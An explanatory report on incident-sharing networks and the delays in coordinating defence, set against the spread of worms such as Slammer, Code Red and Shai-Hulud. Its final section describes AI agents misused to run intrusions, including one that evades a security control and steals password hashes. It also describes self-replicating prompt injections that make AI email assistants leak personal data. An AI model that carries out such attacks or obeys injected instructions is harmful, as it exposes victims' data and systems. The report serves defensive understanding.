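# Incident-Sharing Networks and Attacks That Spread Faster Than They Can Coordinate

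## What incident-sharing networks are and where their delay comes from

An incident-sharing network is any arrangement by which organizations send each other reports of attacks, fraud or failures. Banks, hospitals, power companies and government agencies join because the same attackers tend to try the same methods on many of them. If the first victim describes the attack, the others have a chance to block it. The aim is for "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", in the words of Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security, a US nonprofit. The 2016 *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, repeats his phrase.

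All of this takes time, because people have to spot the attack, write it up, check the report and pass it on, and others then have to read the warning and act on it. An attacker who works by hand through one target after another may leave enough time for that, but a program or an AI system that moves from victim to victim by itself may hit organizations before the warning reaches them.

### Origins

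The first network of this kind was created after an attack that spread faster than people could respond to it. On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help) through a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Within 24 hours it had hit an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the Internet, according to *The Morris Worm*, a retrospective from thirty years later. William Scherlis and Stephen Squires of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) spent 72 hours answering queries and coordinating efforts at Berkeley and MIT to identify and stop the worm, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). Claims Journal also puts the total at about 6,000 machines, so the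 worm seems to have done nearly all of its spreading in the first of those three days.

Scherlis then wrote to the head of the agency to propose a "National Computer Infection Action Team". On 14 November Craig Fields of DARPA and Larry Druffel, who ran the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed to go ahead, and a month later DARPA (1988) announced the team as the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT. DARPA reasoned that computers and networks varied too much for any single organization to keep enough expertise in-house to respond alone. Much of the CERT's job was therefore to prepare a list of technical experts, site managers, and investigators to call when the next worm struck. CERT now refers to any national or organizational team that handles security incidents and issues warnings. Many of these teams call themselves CSIRTs, for computer security incident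 response team.

Ten years later, in *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), President Bill Clinton told officials to encourage the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power, banking, telecommunications and water, to create an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC. The center would gather reports from companies, remove sensitive details and send the results to industry and the government. Companies were to design it themselves, and the White House suggested as a model the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which had technical expertise but no power to regulate or prosecute. The directive also ordered studies of liability and other legal problems that might keep companies from sharing. Congress later addressed these problems by law.

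Although the directive mentions a single center, each industry formed its own, some as early as 1999. The telecommunications industry used an existing body. According to NSTAC, the president's advisory committee on telecommunications, the National Coordinating Center for Telecommunications became that industry's ISAC in early 2000.

### Who belongs to them

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a member body that collects and distributes threat reports for one industry. Infrastructure owners and operators set up these centers, usually as nonprofits, and most take reports and issue warnings around the clock, according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*. The centers cooperate through the council, which has 28 member organizations. It lists E-ISAC, for North America's electricity grid, and FS-ISAC, for finance, among others. The council also claims that many ISACs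 have shared useful information faster than government partners, but it represents the ISACs and gives no figures.

A fraud consortium is a group of banks or payment firms that pool data on fraudulent accounts, devices and payments. Pooling helps because a single bank may see too few frauds to notice a pattern. NIST illustrates this with a hypothetical scenario in which thieves steal millions of card numbers from a large retailer, which notices nothing for several weeks. Card companies find the breach by comparing fraud cases and seeing that all the cards had been used at that retailer. The retailer tells its customers about the theft but does not disclose the method, and in the following weeks the same method works on several other retailers.

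### What a report contains and how it travels

Shared reports most often contain indicators, which are technical traces of an attack that others can search for or block. An indicator may be the network address of a server the attacker uses, a web domain, the subject line of a malicious email, or the fingerprint of a malicious file. A fuller alert adds the affected products, the likely damage, a severity rating and advice on what to do. Longer reports describe how a group of attackers behaves, and this information stays useful after the attackers move to new addresses.

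Much of this information travels by phone, email lists, text messages, and bulletins on a members' website. NIST notes that these methods need no special equipment, but that recipients may have to copy the indicators by hand from the message into security tools. Some members also choose to receive digests, which add delay by bundling several messages into one.

Machine-readable feeds are meant to eliminate manual copying. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard language for writing threat information so that software can process it. TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is a protocol for moving that information between organizations. Both began as specifications from the US Department of Homeland Security, and the standards body OASIS (2021) approved version 2.1 of each in June 2021.

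OASIS's specification *STIX Version 2.1* (2021) includes a sample indicator for the malware Poison Ivy. The record has a name, a date from which it is valid, and a pattern, in this case the fingerprint of one file. A security tool can compare that fingerprint with every file it scans and act on a match without anyone reading the record first. An optional field sets an expiry date, which is useful because attackers abandon network addresses quickly and an old entry may block an innocent later owner.

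TAXII adds a delay because, as OASIS's *Introduction to TAXII* explains, a member's software has to request new records from a server. OASIS has reserved a place in the standard for channels that would push records to subscribers, but version 2.1 does not specify how they work. A bank whose software makes a request once an hour will therefore receive a new record up to an hour late, and half an hour late on average.

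Reports often carry a mark that limits who else may see them. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from the international Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, defines four:

- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only, such as the people in a meeting.
- TLP:AMBER allows sharing inside the recipient's organization and with its clients, where they need to know. A variant, AMBER+STRICT, stops at the organization.
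- TLP:GREEN allows sharing within the recipient's wider community, though not in public.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit.

The marks depend on good faith and, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2022), are not legally binding. A recipient who wants to share information more widely than its mark allows needs the source's explicit permission, and has to wait for someone there to answer. FIRST wrote the scheme mainly for sharing between people, and leaves it to the builders of automated exchanges to decide how software should apply it.

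Tight limits on sharing protect the victim who reports and keep details of an unfixed weakness away from attackers. But Mohaisen, Al-Ibrahim and colleagues (2017) point out in *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence* that an organization outside the trusted circle stays unprotected, and attackers can then use its systems against the members.

### The six steps

Coordination latency is the time from the first sign of an attack at one organization to protective action at the others. It is the sum of six steps:

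latency = notice + decide to report + check + distribute + decide to act + act

The first four steps happen once, at the first victim and at the center. Each organization that receives the warning then completes the last two steps itself, so the same warning can protect one member within an hour and another the following week.

An invented case shows where the delay comes from. At 9:00 one morning, a criminal group sends employees of several financial firms an email that imitates a payroll company and links to a fake login page. The minutes below are illustrative.

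| Step | What happens | Minutes | Waits for a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A clerk at a credit union enters a password on the fake page. A colleague finds the email odd and forwards it to the security team, where an analyst opens it at 10:10. | 70 | Yes |
| Decide to report | The analyst wants to send the email to the ISAC. It contains a customer's name, so a lawyer reviews it first. | 150 | Yes |
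| Check | An ISAC analyst finds that the web domain is one day old and resembles the payroll company's real one, and writes an alert. | 65 | Yes |
| Distribute | The ISAC adds the domain to its TAXII feed. Software at a member bank collects it at the next request. | 15 | No |
| Decide to act | An analyst at the bank sees the entry. The bank uses the same payroll company, so the analyst phones it to make sure the domain is not genuine. | 95 | Yes |
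| Act | The analyst blocks the domain and searches the mail logs for other copies of the email. | 15 | Partly |

The bank is protected at 15:50, after 410 minutes. An instant feed would save 15 of those minutes, less than 4 percent. The example is designed to produce this result, but NIST's guide places the human work at much the same stages.

Executives and legal teams may restrict what a company can share and in how much detail. Concern about reputation can also discourage sharing. At a March 2026 conference, Denise Anderson, the president of the health sector's ISAC, recalled that in the early days of FS-ISAC banks did not want their names on what they shared, and that their reluctance discouraged others (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Members shared more when they could see who was sharing. Companies can report anonymously instead, but NIST warns that recipients may trust anonymous reports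 less and cannot tell whether two of them come from independent sources. The extra checking by recipients may then offset some of the time that anonymity saves the first victim.

Some members contribute little because they fear that what they share will leak. Mohaisen and colleagues count stale indicators as a similar problem, because a member who sends them looks active but gives the others nothing they can use in time.

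Centers have good reason to take their time checking reports, because a false positive, a harmless event flagged as an attack, goes out to every member, and after a few of those, people start ignoring alerts. Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality ISAC, on the same panel as Anderson, asked how the centers could go faster "without diluting the message and without it becoming noise". Health-ISAC is looking at whether AI can speed up its alerts. Lindemoen worried that AI analysis would break the record of where information came from, and said that nothing on the market had earned people's trust.

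Even distribution, the only fully automatic step in the table, can be delayed while people coordinate. Under the 1998 directive, the FBI's new warning center had to coordinate with the intelligence agencies before passing on anything that came from them. Except in extreme emergencies, it also had to do so with a White House coordinator before warning the public of an imminent foreign attack.

NIST advises organizations that receive a warning to confirm that it is correct and relevant, and to weigh the risk of acting against the risk of doing nothing. This goes much faster when they trust the sender. An organization might use an indicator from a trusted source at once but test one from a stranger first. Some organizations accept that they will occasionally block something harmless, while others care so much about staying online that they respond to a suspected attack only by watching more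 closely. Handling marks can also slow the response. If the credit union had marked its report AMBER, the bank's analyst would have needed permission to discuss it with the payroll company, because that company is the bank's supplier, not its client.

A late warning still has some value. The phishing emails reached the bank hours before the alert did, so the block could not stop anyone who had already clicked. The log search could still find those people and let the bank reset their passwords before the criminals used them. In NIST's phishing scenario, the other targets likewise use the shared details to look for machines that the attackers may already control. Cleaning up afterwards helps much less against a worm that does its damage on arrival.

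A network that faces fast attacks has to decide which of the six steps it can shorten, remove or complete before the attack, and what it gives up by doing so. NIST recommends making sharing agreements before an incident. A standing rule that the credit union's analysts may always send domains and sender addresses, but never customer data, would remove the 150 minutes spent on the lawyer, though it might also keep them from sending the one detail that mattered. The bank could save another 95 minutes by loading everything from the ISAC's feed straight into its filters, at the risk that one wrong entry blocks the real payroll company at every member that does the same. If the ISAC also stopped checking, that would save 65 minutes but make wrong entries more likely. All three changes together would cut the 410 minutes to 100, and 70 of those pass before anyone at the credit union knows that something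 is wrong. Whether 100 minutes is soon enough depends on how fast the attack spreads.

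## When a warning can overtake an attack

The credit union's warning took 410 minutes to protect one bank, and it could have taken 100. Either time is short enough against a criminal group that picks one new target a week, but too long against the worm that struck the Internet on 25 January 2003, which infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

### Spread time and breakout time

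Spread time is how long an attack takes to get from its first victim to most of the others. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another inside the same organization. Both measure an attacker's speed, so people can easily quote one when the other is relevant.

Suppose a gang needs five minutes to get from one employee's laptop to a company's file servers, but attacks only one company a week. An outside warning can help that company only if the gang has used the same method before and an earlier victim reported it. The other companies on the gang's list have at least a week, so even a slow warning reaches them in time. A worm, by contrast, may infect only one machine in each company but still hit thousands of companies in the same hour.

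A shared warning mainly helps organizations that the attack has not yet reached. A short breakout time makes an attack hard to contain within one organization, but sharing is pointless only when the attack spreads quickly between organizations. A short breakout time can also hinder sharing, since a company that loses its whole network in five minutes may be unable to report anything.

### The susceptible-infected model

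Worm researchers borrow the susceptible-infected model from the study of infectious disease. It sorts all vulnerable machines into two groups, infected and susceptible, and assumes that each infected machine contacts others at random. Let i be the infected share of the vulnerable machines, from 0 to 1. Let β (beta) be the number of new victims that one infected machine finds per unit of time at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still free. The infected share then grows at the rate

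di/dt = βi(1 − i)

The growth is proportional to i because every infected machine helps to spread the worm. It is also proportional to 1 − i because a contact with a machine that already has the worm achieves nothing. The solution is

i(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which the worm has reached half of the machines. On a graph this is a stretched S. The curve stays near zero for a long while, climbs steeply, and flattens out as the worm runs short of new victims.

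Early on, 1 − i is almost exactly 1, so the growth is plain exponential growth and the number of victims doubles at regular intervals:

doubling time = ln 2 / β ≈ 0.69 / β

Starting from a single machine, a worm needs about 16 doublings to reach half of 75,000 machines, and between 18 and 19 to reach half of 360,000. A population nearly five times as large gives defenders only two or three more doublings.

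A worm that guesses Internet addresses at random chooses from 2^32 possible addresses, about 4.3 billion, in the older and still common numbering system. If N machines are vulnerable and each infected machine tries r addresses a second, then β = rN / 2^32. Worms that exploit popular software therefore spread faster, because more of their guesses reach a vulnerable machine.

### Slammer: three minutes on paper, ten in practice

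In January 2003, the Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, infected at least 75,000 machines by exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server, a database program. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003).

In the model, with those figures and one machine infected at the start, the number of infections doubles seven times in the first minute, reaching about 130 machines, or 0.2 percent. It reaches 19 percent after two minutes and 97 percent after three. The worm is therefore almost undetectable for the first minute, and by the end of the third a warning would come too late for almost everyone.

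The real rate was probably higher. The same report estimates that each infected machine found about seven new victims a minute, or one every 8.5 seconds, which gives a doubling time of 5.9 seconds. Staniford, Moore and colleagues (2004), in *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, call the 8.5 seconds a "time constant", which fits this reading. The Slammer report's 37-minute doubling time for Code Red, an earlier worm, seems to contain the same error. The table gives the model's results for the published and corrected figures.

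| Worm and doubling time | 1% infected | 50% infected | 90% infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 8.5 seconds (as published) | 81 seconds | 2.3 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| Slammer, 5.9 seconds (from the fitted rate) | 57 seconds | 1.6 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| Code Red, 37 minutes (as published) | 7.3 hours | 11.4 hours | 13.3 hours |
| Code Red, 26 minutes (from the fitted rate) | 5.1 hours | 8.0 hours | 9.4 hours |

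*Time from a single infected machine to the given share, with 75,000 vulnerable machines for Slammer and 360,000 for Code Red.*

The real Slammer took about ten minutes to infect more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines, several times longer than the model predicts, because its own traffic filled many of the networks it was spreading through. The whole worm fitted into one packet of 404 bytes, and it sent these packets without waiting for replies, so only a machine's Internet connection limited how fast it could send them. On average each infected machine sent about 4,000 packets a second. After roughly three minutes the worm was sending more than 55 million a second worldwide, and many networks had no capacity left. The model fits the measurements very well up to that point and then fails, because it doesn't account for limits on network capacity.

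Slammer had no destructive code, so its damage came from the traffic it generated. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm caused cancelled flights and cash machine failures, and disrupted data-entry terminals at the 911 emergency service in Bellevue, Washington.

Within an hour, many sites were blocking the type of packet that Slammer used, which was a quick reaction by ordinary standards. Conditions for blocking were close to ideal, because the packets were easy to recognize and few people needed that channel for anything else. Had the worm attacked ordinary web traffic, a block might have done more harm than the worm. Even so, the earliest blocks came long after Slammer had infected nearly every vulnerable machine. They relieved the congested networks, but Moore and colleagues wrote that the filtering "did nothing to limit the spread of the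 worm". They concluded that defenses against worms this fast have to be automatic.

Microsoft gave one warning early enough when it released a patch for the flaw about six months before the attack. Machines with the patch installed were safe however fast the worm moved.

### Code Red: hours to spare, and still too late

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software on 19 July 2001. It infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, and 2,000 a minute at its peak (Moore, Shannon and Brown, *Code-Red*, 2002). With the published doubling time of 37 minutes, the model gives 0.2 percent of vulnerable machines infected after six hours, 6 percent after nine and 67 percent after twelve. On these figures, the credit union's 410 minutes would have been fast enough, because the worm would have infected under 1 percent of vulnerable machines by then.

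The measured spread of Code Red left less time for a warning. The worm started at about 10:00 UTC, and on the curve that Moore and colleagues fitted to their data, half the machines were infected by 16:00. The curve puts infections at about 0.1 percent after 100 minutes, 4 percent after four hours, and nearly 80 percent after 410 minutes. A warning that took 100 minutes would have arrived well before most machines were infected, while one that took 410 minutes would have reached most of its readers too late.

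The study also contains an accidental measurement of how long people took to react. The researchers were recording the worm's probes on a large block of unused addresses until 16:30 UTC, when the recording broke off because someone had installed a filter on a campus router to reduce congestion. That was six and a half hours after the start, when the fitted curve stands at about two thirds.

Most sites had much longer than a day to prepare. The security firm eEye had published the flaw on 18 June, and Microsoft released a patch on 26 June. The first version of the worm appeared on 12 July, but it spread slowly and infected few machines because a programming error made every copy try the same list of addresses. Two eEye researchers analyzed it overnight on 13 July, six days before a version without the error appeared.

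The outbreak itself persuaded more people to fix their machines. The worm was programmed to go quiet and then resume on 1 August, and when it did, each infected machine found about 0.7 new victims an hour, down from 1.8 in July. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, infer from this that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines by then. The second wave still reached about 275,000 addresses on its first day. Hours are enough to get a warning out ahead of a worm like Code Red, but many recipients took weeks to complete the last two of the six steps, deciding to act and acting.

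### How fast the defenders must be

Moore, Shannon and colleagues asked in *Internet Quarantine* (2003) how quickly a defense must work to contain a worm of a given speed. They used "reaction time" to mean the total time needed to detect the attack, distribute the information and activate the defense. This is the same interval as coordination latency, with the human steps included.

Their simulation had 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered among the 2^32 addresses. Each infected machine tried 10 random addresses a second and immediately infected any vulnerable machine it found. In the ideal version, every other machine learned of an infection exactly one reaction time after it happened. The researchers ran each case at least 100 times and counted the infected machines after 24 hours. They reported the 95th percentile, a result that only one run in twenty exceeded, because a worm can spread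 unusually fast if its early guesses happen to hit vulnerable machines. With no defense, the worm had infected 55 percent of the vulnerable machines after four hours in the average run, and 80 percent at the 95th percentile.

One study compared two responses to a worm. In address blocking, the network shares the addresses of infected machines, and everyone then refuses traffic from them. In content filtering, it shares a signature, a pattern that appears in the worm's code, and everyone refuses traffic containing it. Address blocking kept the worm below 1 percent of the machines if the reaction time was under 20 minutes. Content filtering did so with a reaction time of up to two hours.

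Content filtering gives defenders more time than address blocking because one signature stops every copy of the worm, whereas each infected machine's address must be blocked separately. With address blocking, a newly infected machine can attack freely until its address has reached all the defenders. In this simulation, it takes about 20 minutes (1/β) to find its first victim. If defenders block each machine sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. If they take longer, the outbreak grows, however faithfully they keep updating the list. With content filtering, the first infection reveals the signature, and every copy of the worm stops working once it has arrived everywhere. Defenders can distribute the signature during the whole flat beginning of the S-curve, which lasts many times longer than 1/β.

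Shared indicators also differ in how much they cover. A network address covers one machine, while a fingerprint of the malicious code covers every identical copy. Defenders could hardly have compiled a list of the addresses Slammer had infected, because a flaw in the worm's random number generator kept many copies from ever probing the networks that researchers were watching.

Faster worms shorten both limits in proportion. At 100 probes a second, defenders must react within 3 minutes using address blocking, or 18 minutes using content filtering, to hold the worm to 10 percent of the machines. At 1,000 probes a second, content filtering has to act within about 2 minutes, and Slammer averaged 4,000 probes a second. However, the simulated worm behind the 20-minute and two-hour limits doubled about every 14 minutes, faster than the real Code Red, so defenders in 2001 had somewhat more time than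 those limits suggest.

### How many have to take part

All of these limits assume that every machine on the Internet takes part in the defense. Moore and colleagues then dropped that assumption. They used routing records to rebuild the map of the Internet on the day of Code Red, and placed on it 338,652 of the machines the worm had infected. They let only some of the networks filter, with a reaction time of two hours, which had been fast enough when every machine took part.

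When 75 percent of customer networks filtered the traffic at their borders, the worm still reached over 25 percent of vulnerable machines. Filtering by the largest Internet providers worked far better, because most traffic between other networks passes through them. Filters at the 20 largest providers kept the worm to a minority of vulnerable machines, and filters at the 40 largest kept it under 5 percent. Filtering at 100 large providers worked better than filtering at a random half of all customer networks (more than 5,000 networks).

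At 100 probes a second, even the 100 largest providers could not hold the worm below 18 percent, however quickly they reacted. These providers carry about 99 percent of the routes between vulnerable machines, and the worm kept growing over the rest. By a rough calculation with the model, such a worm doubles in about a minute and a half when unhindered, and in a little over two hours if only 1.1 percent of its attempts get through. That still allows about eleven more doublings in the simulated day.

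Who belongs to an incident-sharing network matters as much as how quickly it shares warnings. Halving a sharing center's delay does not help against a worm that spreads among organizations outside the network. A few members that carry other organizations' traffic, such as Internet providers, can protect more machines than thousands of members that can only protect themselves.

### Countermeasures that multiply

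A worm grows exponentially because each victim becomes an attacker, while a sharing center normally serves its members from a fixed number of servers or analysts. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, by Shakkottai and Srikant, analyzes the effect of this difference. It estimates that any countermeasure has about (1/β) ln N to work, the time a worm takes to reach a large share of N machines when each infected machine finds new victims at rate β. This is about seven hours for Code Red, and about eight minutes for a worm with 85,000 targets and a rate of 1.5 victims a minute.

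They then modeled the release of a repair during an outbreak of a worm like Code Red. When machines could get the repair only from a fixed set of servers, about 200,000 of the 360,000 machines were infected at the peak, even if each server could deliver 300 repairs in the time an infected machine took to find one victim. Faster servers hardly helped, because the number of servers stayed fixed while the number of infected machines grew exponentially. When every repaired machine also passed the repair on to others, and the repair spread at the same rate as the worm, the peak was about 110,000 infected machines. At twice the worm's rate, the peak fell to about 1,800, and the outbreak was over in roughly five hours.

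This result depends on a head start. In the simulation, a working repair exists when only 25 machines have the worm, news of the repair reaches everyone quickly, and machines install it without human approval. Those steps took the credit union and the bank almost all of their 410 minutes. The paper estimates that learning of a worm like Code Red within 1.4 hours would require monitoring about 28,000 of the 360,000 vulnerable machines, or one in thirteen.

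Two other analyses reach compatible results. *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches* (Vojnovic and Ganesh, 2005) shows that the number of machines a worm finally infects grows roughly exponentially with the ratio of its infection rate to the repair rate. Slowing the worm or speeding up repair even modestly can therefore save many machines. *Analysis of the Worm Detection problem* (Aspnes, Saia and colleagues) gives a draft proof that, under conditions that let alerts spread fast enough relative to the worm, the share of machines lost approaches zero as the network grows. The proof covers alerts that receiving machines can verify themselves and that travel only between machines that have agreed to accept them.

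### Worms that leave no time

Even a defense that multiplies needs the slow, flat beginning of the worm's S-curve, and an attacker can remove that phase. Staniford and colleagues described the method before Slammer appeared. A worm spends most of its time infecting its first ten thousand or so machines. An attacker can compile a list of likely targets in advance, over months if necessary, and the worm can then run through it in seconds. If it starts with 10,000 of 360,000 machines instead of one, it reaches half of them in about five doublings instead of 18 or 19. In the researchers' simulation, a worm that combined such a list with a method to keep its copies from trying the same addresses infected nearly all of 300,000 machines in about 15 minutes.

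If a worm has a list of every target, it does not need to guess addresses. Staniford and colleagues called this a flash worm and estimated in 2002 that it would take less than 30 seconds to spread. In 2004 they concluded that it could spread much faster. In their simulation, which used measured Internet delays, a Slammer-sized flash worm reached 95 percent of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. Nicol (2006), in *Top speed of flash worms revisited*, points out that this speed depends on the attacker finding and using machines with fast connections, including a starting machine on a 750-megabit link. Nobody had reported a flash worm in the wild when the 2004 paper came out.

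At these speeds, reporting by people is too slow to help. In 2001 people identified new worms mainly by comparing notes on a few email lists, which took hours at best, and Staniford and colleagues argued that people could not communicate fast enough to identify a flash worm before it had infected nearly everything. Automatic exchange between sites would also come too late unless networks held back some suspicious traffic until the sites had compared what they saw. According to the 2004 paper, the defenders' best hope was to keep the attacker from getting the list of vulnerable addresses.

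### What the model leaves out

The simple model assumes that an attack guesses its targets at random. The containment limits also assume that it has only one way in and that its code stays the same from victim to victim. Attackers had broken the first two assumptions by the autumn of 2001.

Code Red II, an unrelated worm that appeared in August of that year, aimed only one probe in eight at the whole Internet and the rest at addresses close to its current victim. Once it had passed a company's firewall, it spread quickly among the machines inside. Moore and colleagues suggest treating such a worm as one with a larger β. Staniford and colleagues think its spread is much harder to model, because it depends on how vulnerable machines cluster. Random guessing also helps defenders, because it sends probes to unused addresses where researchers can count them. A worm with a good list of targets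 sends few such probes, so defenders take longer to notice it even though they have less time to do so.

Nimda, which followed in September, had at least five ways to spread, including email attachments, infected web pages and the back doors that Code Red II had left behind. A filter for one left the others open. Many firewalls let email through and relied on mail servers to recognize known attacks, but the servers could not recognize a new attack in its first minutes or hours.

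The assumption that the worm's code doesn't change matters most, because content filtering gives defenders more time to respond only if it holds. If a worm rewrites itself for each victim, no single signature matches every copy, and in the extreme case defenders need a new signature for every infected machine. Content filtering then works no better than address blocking, and the time defenders have to respond to the simulated Code Red falls from two hours to 20 minutes.

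## How fast attacks move now, and how much of it is AI

Security companies publish new figures for attack speed every year, but most are breakout times. Figures for spread time, which matters more for incident sharing, are scarcer.

### Inside one organization

CrowdStrike, a US company that sells intrusion-detection software, introduced breakout time as a measure in 2018. The average for criminal groups was 98 minutes in 2021 and 48 minutes in 2024. CrowdStrike (2026) reports an average of 29 minutes for 2025, with the fastest case taking 27 seconds. The company describes the drop in the average from 2024 to 2025 as a 65 percent increase in speed, which is a 40 percent reduction in time.

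Feminella and Keyes (2026), in *Speed Wins When Identity Fails*, report an average breakout time of 34 minutes and a fastest of 4 minutes across thousands of incidents that their employer, the security company ReliaQuest, investigated in 2025. The similar averages from two companies are somewhat reassuring, but both companies used their own cases, which probably leave out organizations that nobody monitors. Both also sell defenses against these attacks. ReliaQuest recommends automated response and advertises that its own product contains attacks in 4 minutes on average, the same length as its fastest recorded breakout.

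ReliaQuest mainly attributes the speed to stolen access. In 47 percent of incidents, the attackers held a powerful account before they entered the network, so they could skip the slow step of gaining one. Criminals have also become better at dividing the work. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports that a group that broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to pass its access to a second group in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025, according to the security company Mandiant. Mandiant partly attributes the drop to the first group installing the second group's tools in advance.

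An intruder who only wants data may not need to reach a second machine. The fastest data theft ReliaQuest reported took 6 minutes from entry. The fastest cases at Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, took 72 minutes, four times faster than the year before.

Victims respond much more slowly. On 21 September 2026 attackers used two previously unknown flaws to enter the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, and AI agents ran the rest of the attack. The institute detected them in 19 minutes, took 19 hours to mount a first response and needed another nine hours to contain the attack, Columbus reports. It is a nonprofit whose volunteers had to assemble in person, so a company with a night shift should do better. Detection was faster than CrowdStrike's average breakout time, but response and containment took almost 90 times as long as detection.

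### From a published flaw to an attack

When someone publishes a software flaw, every organization that runs the software becomes a possible victim at the same time. The time from disclosure to exploitation is therefore more useful to an incident-sharing network than breakout time.

CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that, for flaws with published working attack code, 88 percent of the exploitation it observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's release. Two groups that it links to China attacked within 24 hours. These figures cover only flaws that attackers used, so they do not show what share of all flaws is exploited that quickly. They also count from the release of the attack code, which may come after the flaw is first disclosed. Rapid7, another security company, gives an average of three days for serious flaws.

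Defenders had weeks to prepare for Code Red and months for Slammer. Two old worms are weak evidence of a trend, but defenders clearly have less time now. An ISAC can easily send a warning within 48 hours, but its members may not be able to test and install a patch that quickly, and the number of patches is rising. The Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in October 2026, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

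### From one victim to the next

The recent attack most like the early worms is Shai-Hulud, a worm that attackers released in September 2025 on npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers download packages of code. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for passwords and for the token that lets a maintainer publish to npm. It then used any token it found to publish infected versions of the maintainer's other packages.

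The first infected package appeared on 14 September, and programmers were publicly warning one another the next day. GitHub, which runs npm, removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads that contained the worm's indicators. CISA issued its alert on 23 September, nine days after the start.

Shai-Hulud could spread only as fast as people and automatic build systems installed updates, so a day-old warning still protected many of them. It also had to pass through a single registry, where GitHub could filter it for everyone at once, much as the largest Internet providers could have done with Code Red.

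A second version came out on 24 November 2025, while npm was still phasing out the long-lived tokens that the first one had stolen. It ran at an earlier stage of installation, and victims' secrets soon appeared in more than 25,000 public code repositories. At one point the security company Wiz counted about a thousand new repositories every half hour. Attackers kept using software packages in 2026. CrowdStrike describes a criminal group that compromised more than 300 software dependencies in one day to collect passwords, and a North Korean group that slipped malicious code into 131 packages of an AI framework.

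AI-run campaigns have so far worked differently, with one operator attacking many organizations from a central point. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The AI also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords that did not work.

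Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent, closing accounts and notifying victims as it went. It published an account about two months after first detecting the campaign. Anthropic could see activity against all thirty targets because the attackers were using its model, whereas an ISAC for banks would have seen only the activity aimed at banks.

The same method has since reached ordinary targets. Columbus describes an attacker who used AI agents to compromise at least 15 healthcare organizations in Argentina. One Claude Code agent chose the next task and a second carried it out. In one network, the agent changed tactics 29 seconds after a security control blocked it. Seventeen minutes later, it had taken five password hashes (scrambled passwords that can sometimes be used directly) from the server that manages accounts. CrowdStrike traced this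 attacker and three others between May and August 2026, after all four left their tools in folders that anyone could open.

Fifteen hospitals or clinics in one country are the kind of group an ISAC exists to protect. No warning could have saved the one that lost its hashes in 17 minutes. The first victim could have warned the fifteenth only if enough hours or days passed between the two attacks, and security companies rarely publish that interval.

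### Instructions that pass between AI agents

An AI agent that reads email or web pages may follow instructions hidden in the text as if they came from its user. If the hidden text also tells the agent to repeat it in outgoing messages, the next agent to read those messages may do the same, and the text spreads like a computer worm. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this in 2024 with a message that made AI email assistants in a test environment leak personal data and copy the message into their replies.

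In the same year, Xiangming Gu and colleagues simulated a million agents that chatted in random pairs. They planted one manipulated image in one agent's memory, and after 27 to 31 rounds nearly all the agents were behaving harmfully. The infected share followed the same S-curve as a worm's spread, measured in rounds of chat instead of seconds.

How fast such an attack spreads would depend on how often agents exchange messages. Thirty rounds take half an hour at one round a minute, but more than a week among assistants that answer three or four emails a day. The simulation probably exaggerates the danger, because all million agents ran the same open model, so an image that fooled one could fool any of them. Real agents run on different models and do not choose their partners at random.

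### Hutchins's objection

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, thinks AI has little to do with why attackers are getting faster. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026), he argued that the trend began before generative AI, and that security companies blame AI because they have AI products to sell.

The breakout figures partly support this. ChatGPT, the first mass-market language model, appeared on 30 November 2022, but CrowdStrike's average breakout time had already fallen from 98 minutes in 2021 to 84 in 2022. It then fell to 62 minutes in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025. The yearly drop has been fairly steady in minutes, between 14 and 22, but has grown as a percentage, from 14 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2025. Five yearly averages cannot show the cause, and stolen accounts and faster hand-overs between criminals could produce the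 same decline. Even CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, told a conference on 1 September 2026 that the 27-second breakout was "human speed with better tools".

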